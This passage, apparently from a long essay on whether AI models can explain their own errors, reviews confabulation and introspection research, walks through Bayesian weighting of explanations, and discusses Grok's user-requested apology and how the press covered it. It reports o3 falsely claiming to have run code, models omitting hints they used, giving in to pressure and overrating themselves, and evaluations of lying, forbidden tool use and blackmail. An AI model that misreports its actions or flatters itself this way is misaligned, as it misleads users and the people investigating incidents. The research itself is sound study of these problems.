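In *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (Ars Technica, August 2025), Benj Edwards based his argument on how chatbots work rather than on an analogy with human confabulation. He wrote that there is no stable person behind the chat window to interview, and that a model asked about an error produces text that resembles explanations of errors. He added that because text generation is partly random, a model may describe itself differently each time it is asked the same question.

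Most of this argument is sound, but the point about randomness is weaker than it may seem. An honest witness also words things differently on different days. Grok's accounts of its suspension were suspicious because they contradicted each other. Even with all randomness turned off, a model could give the same false explanation every time.

The human studies can't settle the matter either, because models and people differ in ways that affect the outcome. Participants in the face experiment had to rely on memory, whereas a model can often reread the exact text of its earlier answers. The split-brain patient's explanation failed because of a specific cut in his brain, and nobody has shown that language models have an equivalent. Models have also been trained on many human explanations, so they could reproduce the style of human confabulation without sharing its cause. The human studies are useful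 mainly for their method, in which the experimenter knows or controls the real cause.

### Explanations for events that never happened

The blog AI Weirdness opened new conversations with ChatGPT and asked it to apologize for advice it had never given. In one, the user complained that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized and said it had given too much weight to "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also explained why it had supposedly approved of trading a cow for three beans.

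These examples are absurd enough that ChatGPT may have been playing along with a joke. The blog therefore tried a more ordinary example, and falsely complained that ChatGPT had advised planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice in future. A gardener would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, but ChatGPT had given no advice, so the cause it described didn't exist. The demonstration is informal and doesn't show how often this happens, or whether ChatGPT does better when the advice is real, but it does show that an accusation alone can produce a specific, believable explanation.

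Shkolnikov tested something similar under controlled conditions with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model was given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. These answers could not have been reports of an earlier choice, because every run had exactly the same text, and therefore the same internal state, up to the question. A run that answered 3 differed from one that answered 7 only because of random word selection after the question.

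When Shkolnikov put a secret choice into the context first, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability, so they could report a choice that actually existed. Once a randomly selected option was in the conversation, the models wrote reasons that supported it, but when the context had included a reason from the start, they recovered that reason.

Models also invent actions. The nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025) reports that o3 often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, o3 said it had run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In another, it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number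 was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

o3 could not have miscopied the digit, because there had been no program to copy from, although a copying mistake would be a good guess if a human programmer had given a wrong digit. Transluce suggested that one contributing factor might be that the system discarded o3's earlier reasoning between turns, so the model had to explain an answer without seeing how it had reached it. That would be confabulation by the definition above, although Transluce could not rule out that training had rewarded o3 for bluffing.

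### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

Anthropic has also studied a case where a model used one process and described another, whereas in the earlier cases there was no event or no reason to report. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute model that approximates Claude's calculations with "features", units of activity that people can often interpret, such as one that represents a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced the answer.

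Claude did not add the way children learn to at school. It used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other route found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a memorized fact, that such a sum ends in 5.
3. Claude combined the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

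The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. Claude replied that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers had traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made Claude switch to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but it is false as an account of how Claude produced its answer.

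An experiment gives some support to the traced method. In another text, Claude used the same addition feature to predict the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit. But the substitute model is only an approximation, and the method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The researchers also selected examples they found interesting. They traced how Claude produced "95", but not how it produced the explanation.

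### Hints that change an answer

Researchers can also control the cause by planting it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question once as written and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this method with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favored the answer, and another was a claim that the model had picked it in a previous conversation.

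The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times after a hint in words. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, according to a judge model that checked whether the reasoning depended on it. A method that first looked for key phrases put the figure at 82.6%. The gap can be larger for individual hints, such as the Stanford professor, where the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The methods differ in how they treat cases where a model mentions the professor but still presents the conclusion as its own.

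Models acknowledged the hint about a previous conversation least often, in 35.5% of cases according to the judge. This is unfortunate for incident investigations, because users often tell an assistant what it said before. Acknowledgment rates also varied widely by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better.

Models acknowledge hints less often in the answers users see than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a related analysis of 10,506 cases, found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not their answers in 55.4% of cases, and in neither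 in 11.8%.

Most of these omissions aren't confabulations, because the model had the relevant information. It named the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. That might mislead a user, but developers could fix it by showing the reasoning or requiring the answer to disclose the hint. The 11.8% are better candidates for confabulation, though in some of these cases the hint may not have influenced the model at all. Young ran each version of a question once, and models sometimes change their answers for unrelated reasons.

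These experiments also concern reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A user who asks "why did you do that?" gets an explanation written afterward, often when the model can no longer see that reasoning. High rates of acknowledgment in the reasoning don't guarantee high rates in the later explanation.

### Swapping a model's answer

Wu adapted the choice-blindness experiment for 15 models. Each model picked the better of two AI responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then falsely told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3 rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised the same response as "focused, clear, and relevant" after the experimenter said the model had preferred it.

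That was not typical. Nine of the 15 models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models did far better than the people in Wu's study, who let 91% of the swaps pass. But the models' task was easier because they could read the original choice in the conversation.

To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test after a first turn that contained only the choice. Acceptance of the swaps rose significantly in four of the 15 models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost every swap, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that models in general stopped noticing them. Some language models will therefore justify any choice attributed to them, but not all will.

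Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. After an incident, an angry user is more likely to press an assistant than to misquote it calmly, and an explanation obtained under pressure may reflect what the user wanted to hear.

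A model may also be inclined to defend an earlier answer because the conversation attributes that answer to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) showed a model an initial answer and let it reconsider. The model tended to keep the answer when told the answer was its own, but this tendency largely disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model of similar size.

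Models detect edits to their reasoning less reliably than swaps of their answers. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models reasoning texts, half of them altered, and asked whether anyone had tampered with the text. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that tampering was possible, and then they did only slightly better. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were no better than chance.

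The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. They could often locate an irrelevant sentence the researchers had inserted, but almost never a missing or reworded step. Napa and colleagues tested only whether models notice changes and did not ask them to justify their answers afterward. If a model misses an edit, though, any explanation it bases on the edited text will repeat the mistake. The researchers could not run the test on the leading commercial models, which don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

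### Explaining a misjudged age

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) examined the explanations that models give after learning they were wrong. It used three handwritten answers to an exam question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", from writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager wrote formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets, so the styles were not what most people would expect from the writers' ages. Six models had to match each answer to a writer, give their confidence, and name the clue they had used. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

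The study had 1,081 sessions under six sets of conditions. In three of those sets (603 sessions), Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its original choices, right or wrong. She counted how many explanations contained a form of the word "stereotype". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which Lee told the models nothing about where the answers came from.

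| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model, the most confident, and by far the most self-critical. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgments.

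The comparison with GPT-4o makes this more convincing. The two models made nearly the same mistakes. Each attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old in 25 of 42 sessions, and usually chose the 45-year-old in the rest. Yet DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in most of its explanations, while GPT-4o almost never did. It seems more likely that DeepSeek V4 has a more apologetic style than that the mistakes had different causes.

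The study doesn't show whether explaining a mistake helps a model correct it, because no model got a second try after the reveal. Each session also started afresh, so nothing a model wrote in one could help it in the next. Lee acknowledges this and proposes presenting the answers again in a new order within the same session. The study also uses only three texts on one topic, and counting words can't distinguish a model that blames itself for stereotyping from one that mentions stereotyping for some other reason.

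DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may be right, since its errors are consistent with treating formal writing as a sign of age. But anyone who saw its guesses next to the correct ages could have proposed the same explanation. A researcher could test the diagnosis by rewriting the teenager's answer in a casual style, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the model guesses a lower age.

Some of Lee's other conditions are closer to such a test. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final reduced its accuracy from 94% to 69%, while a neutral label made no difference. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%. These comparisons show that the added information changed the models' judgments. None of the 603 explanations could show a cause on its own.

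### The objection that some explanations are accurate

A critic could reply that researchers have looked for failures, and that models often explain themselves correctly. There is good evidence for the second point. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the models recovered a reason that had been in the context from the beginning. In Young's, models acknowledged the hint in most of their reasoning texts. Chacón Sartori also found that accuracy depends on what a model can observe. The rate of correct explanations was 31 percentage points lower than the rate of successful actions in a task where the relevant causes were hard to observe, and 30 points higher in a task where they were easy to observe.

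A single example, such as the traced sum or the imaginary radish, is enough to show that a fluent explanation can be wrong about its cause or have no cause behind it, but not how often that happens. The hint and swap experiments do measure rates, but only for artificial causes that were in the model's context. A model has less to work from when the cause is hidden, as with fine-tuning or a server fault, so those rates are probably too optimistic for many real incidents.

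An accurate explanation also doesn't show that a model has access to the cause of its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and asked what else a doctor should check. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This explanation matched the features the researchers traced. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude answered, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead.

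Claude's medical explanation matched what had produced its answer, but its explanation of the sum did not. Both were textbook explanations that Claude might have written about someone else's answer, and in medicine the textbook method happened to be the one Claude had used. Finding out whether a model knows anything about itself beyond what a textbook would suggest requires comparing it with an outsider who has the same information.

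## What models know about themselves, and why it is not knowledge of causes

People know some things about their own minds that nobody else can observe, such as what they are thinking about. Philosophers call this privileged access. If a language model had something similar, its explanation of an incident might deserve more weight than an outsider's guess. Researchers have tested for it in several ways since 2024 and found limited evidence of it. But that evidence concerns what a model is computing or how it tends to behave, whereas the cause of an incident is often something people did to the model beforehand.

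### States, tendencies and history

Suppose the shop's assistant quotes 90 days because the model's developer fine-tuned it on old customer emails in March. The model could know about:

- **its present state**, for example that its activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question, already represent "90 days" before it answers
- **its tendency**, for example that it quotes 90 days to most customers who ask about returns
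- **its history**, for example that it began doing so because of the March fine-tune

The shop can learn what caused the error only from the model's history, because the fine-tune produced both the state and the tendency. Similarly, a woman can know that her heart is racing, and that it often races in the afternoon, without knowing that the café has stopped giving her decaf.

The distinction matters most when the cause is hidden. If an outdated policy page is in the model's context and the model correctly reports that the page shaped its answer, the shop knows which page to remove.

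### Comparing a model with an outsider

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to show why an outsider is needed. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that the model was judging by the sentence's style. If the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reported a low temperature. Its self-reports were no more accurate than chance or another model's guesses. As with many causes of incidents, an operator sets temperature outside the text, and the model can only infer it.

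Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed a more general test in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on examples of the first model's behavior. Both models then answered hypothetical questions about the first model's behavior on new tasks, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. If the first model answers more accurately, it probably has information about itself that the examples didn't contain.

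Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate the reply it would give and then identify the property it was asked about.

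*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that this kind of advantage could come from differences between the two models rather than introspection. Testing in both directions shows that neither model is simply the better predictor. But a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, which alone might make its own behavior easier to predict.

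The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would change its answer under influences such as "Are you sure?", a question that matters more for incidents. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5%. Models also did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long reply they would write, such as the name of the main character in a story. Most incidents involve long replies or long series of actions.

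Another of their experiments resembles the situation after an update. They took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, so its self-knowledge had partly kept up with the update. But the model could predict its new behavior without knowing that it had been updated or that the training text came from Claude. And the more closely a model's self-description follows its current behavior, the less it preserves of the earlier behavior, which an investigator would want for comparison.

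### Words placed in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state directly and checked whether its reports changed too. To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a user asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activations while it read something else, a technique called concept injection.

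In the main experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

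The model did much worse without that explanation. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model appeared to notice the injected concept in 2 of 50 replies. A customer who asks an assistant why it got the returns policy wrong also doesn't tell it what sort of interference to look for.

Lindsey also tested whether models can recognize words that they didn't choose. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, and the model often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have this effect.

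Because of the controls, this is good evidence that the model consulted its earlier activations and did not just judge whether "bread" suited the sentence. That ability could be useful after an incident, because developers can insert turns that an assistant never wrote. But the experiment also shows that a model can be right about its state and wrong about how that state arose. The model's activations did represent bread before the reply, as its answer implied, but Lindsey had supplied both the word and the thought. The model even invented a reason why bread had come to mind, although in one case it withdrew the reason as too bizarre.

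### Noticing that something is unusual

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that experiments like these have not established introspection in a strong sense, which it says requires two things. First, the model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain (privileged access). Second, the model must form a representation *about* its internal state, such as "my normal processing was altered", and not merely react to that state. For comparison, the paper describes a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

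Some researchers had claimed success on tasks where they compute labels from a model's activations, show the model labeled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers without access to those activations. One task involved conflicts between a model's knowledge and a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The classifier received only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", yet it matched or beat the models' own reports. It scored 57% and 50% on two sets of labels where Gemma 3 27B had scored 48% and 42%. The models may still have used their activations, but the results don't show that they needed to.

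Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition, because the text is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. But Lindsey compared injected trials only with untouched ones, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt itself pushed the model toward a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a word. They told the model that all three kinds of trial were possible and asked which one it was in. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one wording of the question.

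| What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injected thought | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama named the prompt as the cause more often when the cause was internal than when the prompt was responsible. In more than half of the trials with a manipulated prompt, it reported that nothing had happened, although the manipulating text was in its context. With another wording, its choices between the two kinds of interference were close to chance. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt.

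These were open-weight models, and outsiders could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. A later paper on injection, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. That makes it more likely that detection is real, but a model that raises no false alarms can still confuse two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues also think that developers could probably train models to distinguish them. For now, a model that notices something wrong may not be able to tell whether the problem lies in its prompt or inside the model, which an engineer investigating an incident needs to know.

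### How well models predict their own tendencies

An assistant that knew when it tends to misbehave could help investigators narrow down a cause, even if it knew nothing about its history. The evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used to test twelve models' self-predictions covered nine kinds of behavior:

- bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user disputes it
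- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking rules
- handing an airline customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar harms when the model's goals are under threat

Each evaluation had several conditions, such as exam subjects in the test of disputed answers, and the models predicted how often they would show the behavior in each. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behavior, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

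To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI assistants, the researchers ran controls in which they asked about AI agents in general or asked a different model.

| Information provided | Model predicts itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record |
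| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general; 0.35 from the average of other models' predictions about themselves |
| Other models' measured behavior | Not applicable | 0.53 from the average of that behavior |

The models did not beat the controls with any of these kinds of information. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. With the measured record, the outsider had a clear advantage, so whatever the models knew about themselves did not help them interpret their own past behavior. Each model's predictions also fit other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

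These results are unsurprising for exam accuracy, where the models behaved nearly alike. They found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% was specific to a model, so there was a lot for a model to know about itself. Yet even for models that saw the exact tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rule-breaking was only 0.11. This figure is rough, because there were only seven tasks per model and the models saw only how each conversation began.

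After the researchers accounted for how other models behave, predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information. That information may reflect self-knowledge, but a model could also get it by reading the questions differently from the other models.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when given only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Many of the first-person answers were exactly 0%, and seem to express a policy ("I would not") instead of an estimate. An assistant that insists after an incident that it almost never does such things may be showing the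 same bias.

Larger models did not do noticeably better. Self-reports from the larger models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, correlated with their behavior only 0.02 more strongly than those from smaller models. The margin of error was wide enough that larger models could still be modestly better.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior to try to teach them about themselves. The models got better at predicting the behavior covered by the training, but the training also changed that behavior, so some models partly described how they used to behave. A version of the training based on Binder's method raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%. The same model's descriptions of its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

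Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a property of a single reply because the computation that produces the reply represents that property. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any single computation. To find its own rate, a model would have to run itself in many situations and count the results, or look up a record of somebody else doing so. An assistant with access to such a record could describe its tendencies accurately, but so could anyone else who read it.

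### Why perfect introspection would not be enough

Future models may become much better at introspection, but even a model that could read all its weights and activations would sometimes be unable to identify what caused an incident, because different histories can produce exactly the same weights and activations.

The shop's assistant is in this position once someone has corrected the typo in its prompt or the software has dropped the outdated page from its context. It gives the same explanations whether the typo or the page caused the error.

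With the servers working normally, the probability of any reply R depends only on the weights W and the context K. If two histories H₁ and H₂ lead to the same W and K, then

P(R | H₁) = P(R | W, K) = P(R | H₂).

Better introspection could improve the assistant's knowledge of W and of the activations that K produces, but both are the same in the two histories. Finding the cause therefore requires evidence from outside the model, such as the edit log or the retrieval log.

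Even while an edit is in place, as with Grok's instruction about South Africa, introspection could at best show a model that the instruction was the reason for its answer, but not how the instruction got there.

This argument applies only to histories that leave the same weights and context. Two different sets of fine-tuning data will rarely change the weights in exactly the same way, so the model may contain evidence of which set it was trained on. Researchers have begun training models to describe what fine-tuning changed in them.

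A trace can exist without the model being able to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences to read, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

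Models can therefore learn to report traces they previously could not, even without special training in introspection. However, the final model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers made the same kind of change a few layers later in the network. The changes were also large, at four times the typical size of the model's activations. A correct answer identifies only where the change occurred, not who made it or why.

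The fine-tuned models' partial descriptions of their earlier behavior were a different kind of trace. A developer who compared these descriptions with the models' current behavior could suspect that something had changed. A model would need measurements of its own current behavior to make the same comparison.

### How much an explanation should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how much weight to give an assistant's explanation. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a prompt edit caused an incident, and the assistant then blames the prompt. The probability that the edit was responsible is now

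P(edit | blame) = P(blame | edit) × P(edit) / [P(blame | edit) × P(edit) + P(blame | other cause) × P(other cause)].

If the assistant blames the prompt 80% of the time whatever the cause, the probability that the prompt was the cause is still 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40), or 50%, so the investigator has learned nothing from the explanation. A confident or detailed explanation helps only if the confidence or detail varies with the cause.

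If the assistant instead blames the prompt 90% of the time when the prompt is responsible and 20% of the time when it isn't, its explanation raises the probability that the prompt is responsible from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. That would be a good reason to check the prompt's edit history first, but it wouldn't prove that the prompt was responsible. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only one incident in ten came from a prompt edit, the same explanation would raise the probability from 10% to 33%, and some other cause would still be more likely.

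A model's explanation can even be evidence against the cause it names. Singh and colleagues found that Llama blamed the prompt in 27.7% of the trials where the prompt was responsible and 37.6% of those with an injected concept. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, Llama's blaming the prompt should lower the probability that the prompt was responsible from 50% to about 42%. Its reports of an injected thought were more useful, and would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to about 70%. Both results are approximate because the rates varied a lot between concepts.

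Asking the same assistant again usually adds less than a second opinion would. Ten answers based on the same misleading page will agree with each other, whatever the real cause. An answer from somebody who has read the server logs is more useful because it draws on different evidence.

A developer can measure how often an assistant rightly or wrongly blames the prompt by staging incidents with known causes and asking the assistant to explain each one. The staged incidents have to match the conditions under which users will ask, including whether the faulty prompt is still in the context.

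## Who speaks for an incident: spokespersons, investigators and the press

Most people who read an assistant's explanation of an incident don't know how often the assistant names the right cause. They see a sentence in a post or a headline and judge it partly by who seems to be speaking. If it comes from an account with a product's name, they may take it for the company's own statement.

### What a spokesperson needs

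A spokesperson has authority to speak for an organization, has access to the facts, and is accountable for errors. For example, an airline appoints a press officer to speak for it, and she can call the engineers to find out why a flight was canceled. If she misleads passengers, she may lose her job and the airline may face a lawsuit. Other people who talk about accidents have different combinations of authority, access and accountability.

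| Speaker | Authority to speak for the company | Access to the facts | Answerability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press officer | Yes | Through colleagues | Personal, and the company's too |
| Employee who leaks a document | No | Good, within her own work | Personal, often at a high price |
| Accident investigator | No, speaks for the investigating agency | Broad, often backed by legal powers | To the agency, and to anyone who checks the published evidence |
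| Assistant with a public account | Unclear | Its context, its weights and its searches | None of its own |

Grok doesn't fully meet any of the three conditions. xAI clearly permits it to chat on X about subjects such as baseball, but that doesn't authorize it to announce what xAI is investigating. xAI has also blurred this distinction by using Grok's account to post its engineers' findings on the "MechaHitler" incident. Grok also has less access to information than a press officer, who can ask a colleague why something happened and reply the next day. Grok replies within seconds from whatever text it has.

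Grok also has no job, savings or professional license to lose. xAI can retrain it, but retraining doesn't help people who relied on an earlier answer, and it improves Grok's explanations only if someone has found out which ones were false.

### An apology on request

Around the end of 2025, X users were asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis, and Grok was posting the results publicly. On December 28 it posted a sexualized image of two young girls. A user then told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the reply, a letter addressed to the "Community". Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the image, called it "a failure in safeguards", and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

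When other users asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote a letter dismissing the image as "just pixels" and telling anyone who couldn't handle innovation to "maybe log off". Users also asked it to rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character.

Grok was responding to different requests about the same incident, so readers couldn't tell from its remorse whether anyone at xAI regretted the image. The sentence about a review was the most misleading part because it described what people at xAI were doing, and nothing suggests that Grok had any information about that.

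Many news organizations nevertheless treated this letter, or similar replies, as a statement from someone in charge. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collects examples, including the Newsweek headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters began its headline with "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) adds The Hill, the Guardian and Ars Technica, which only months earlier had published Edwards's warning about asking chatbots to explain their mistakes. According to Techdirt, most of the stories didn't mention that a user had requested the apology.

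When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Grok also kept producing the images. According to a Wired count cited by Techdirt, it published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes the following Tuesday. X began to restrict the feature later in January.

Molloy argues that the headlines helped xAI avoid blame by giving the impression that someone had found the fault and was repairing it. Molloy would have preferred a headline reporting that xAI answered questions about the images with an insult. Lorenz compares quoting Grok to quoting Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal. The comparison is right about authority, since nobody at either company approved the words. It is less apt because Grok's text is the output of xAI's own product, while search results mostly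 show other people's pages.

Techdirt and Molloy also argue that Grok can't apologize because it isn't human or sentient, but their criticism doesn't depend on that claim. A company isn't sentient either, yet it can apologize through a chief executive who has the authority to commit it and will have to answer for the commitment. Grok would have lacked that authority when it wrote its letter, even if it had feelings.

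Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Lorenz quotes, has "some sympathy" for the reporters. They had asked the company for comment, it had brushed them off, and "the only response we have is this Grok reply". This explains the headlines but does little to justify them, because readers needed to know that the company had refused to comment, and the reporters gave them the Grok quotation instead.

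Reporters can quote an assistant's output as a sample of what the product writes, if they print the request that produced it and don't present it as the company's position. Banning such quotes would go too far, since users exposed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump by quoting Grok.

### Rules for people who explain accidents

Aviation, medicine and the courts have dealt for decades with people who want to explain an accident before anyone has finished investigating it.

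The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, lets the airline and the aircraft's maker take part as "parties" because they know the equipment. In return, parties generally may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does (49 CFR 831.13), though they may share it inside their own organizations with people who need it to deal with a safety problem. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company briefed reporters about the door plug that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9. The NTSB objected that Boeing had disclosed unpublished details and speculated about the cause.

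An interested party can mislead people about a cause by choosing which true facts to release first. In April 2018, the NTSB ended Tesla's role in the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla published data from the car suggesting that the driver had not had his hands on the wheel despite earlier warnings. In its final report in 2020, the NTSB faulted the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, but it also faulted Tesla's Autopilot software, which had steered the car out of its lane.

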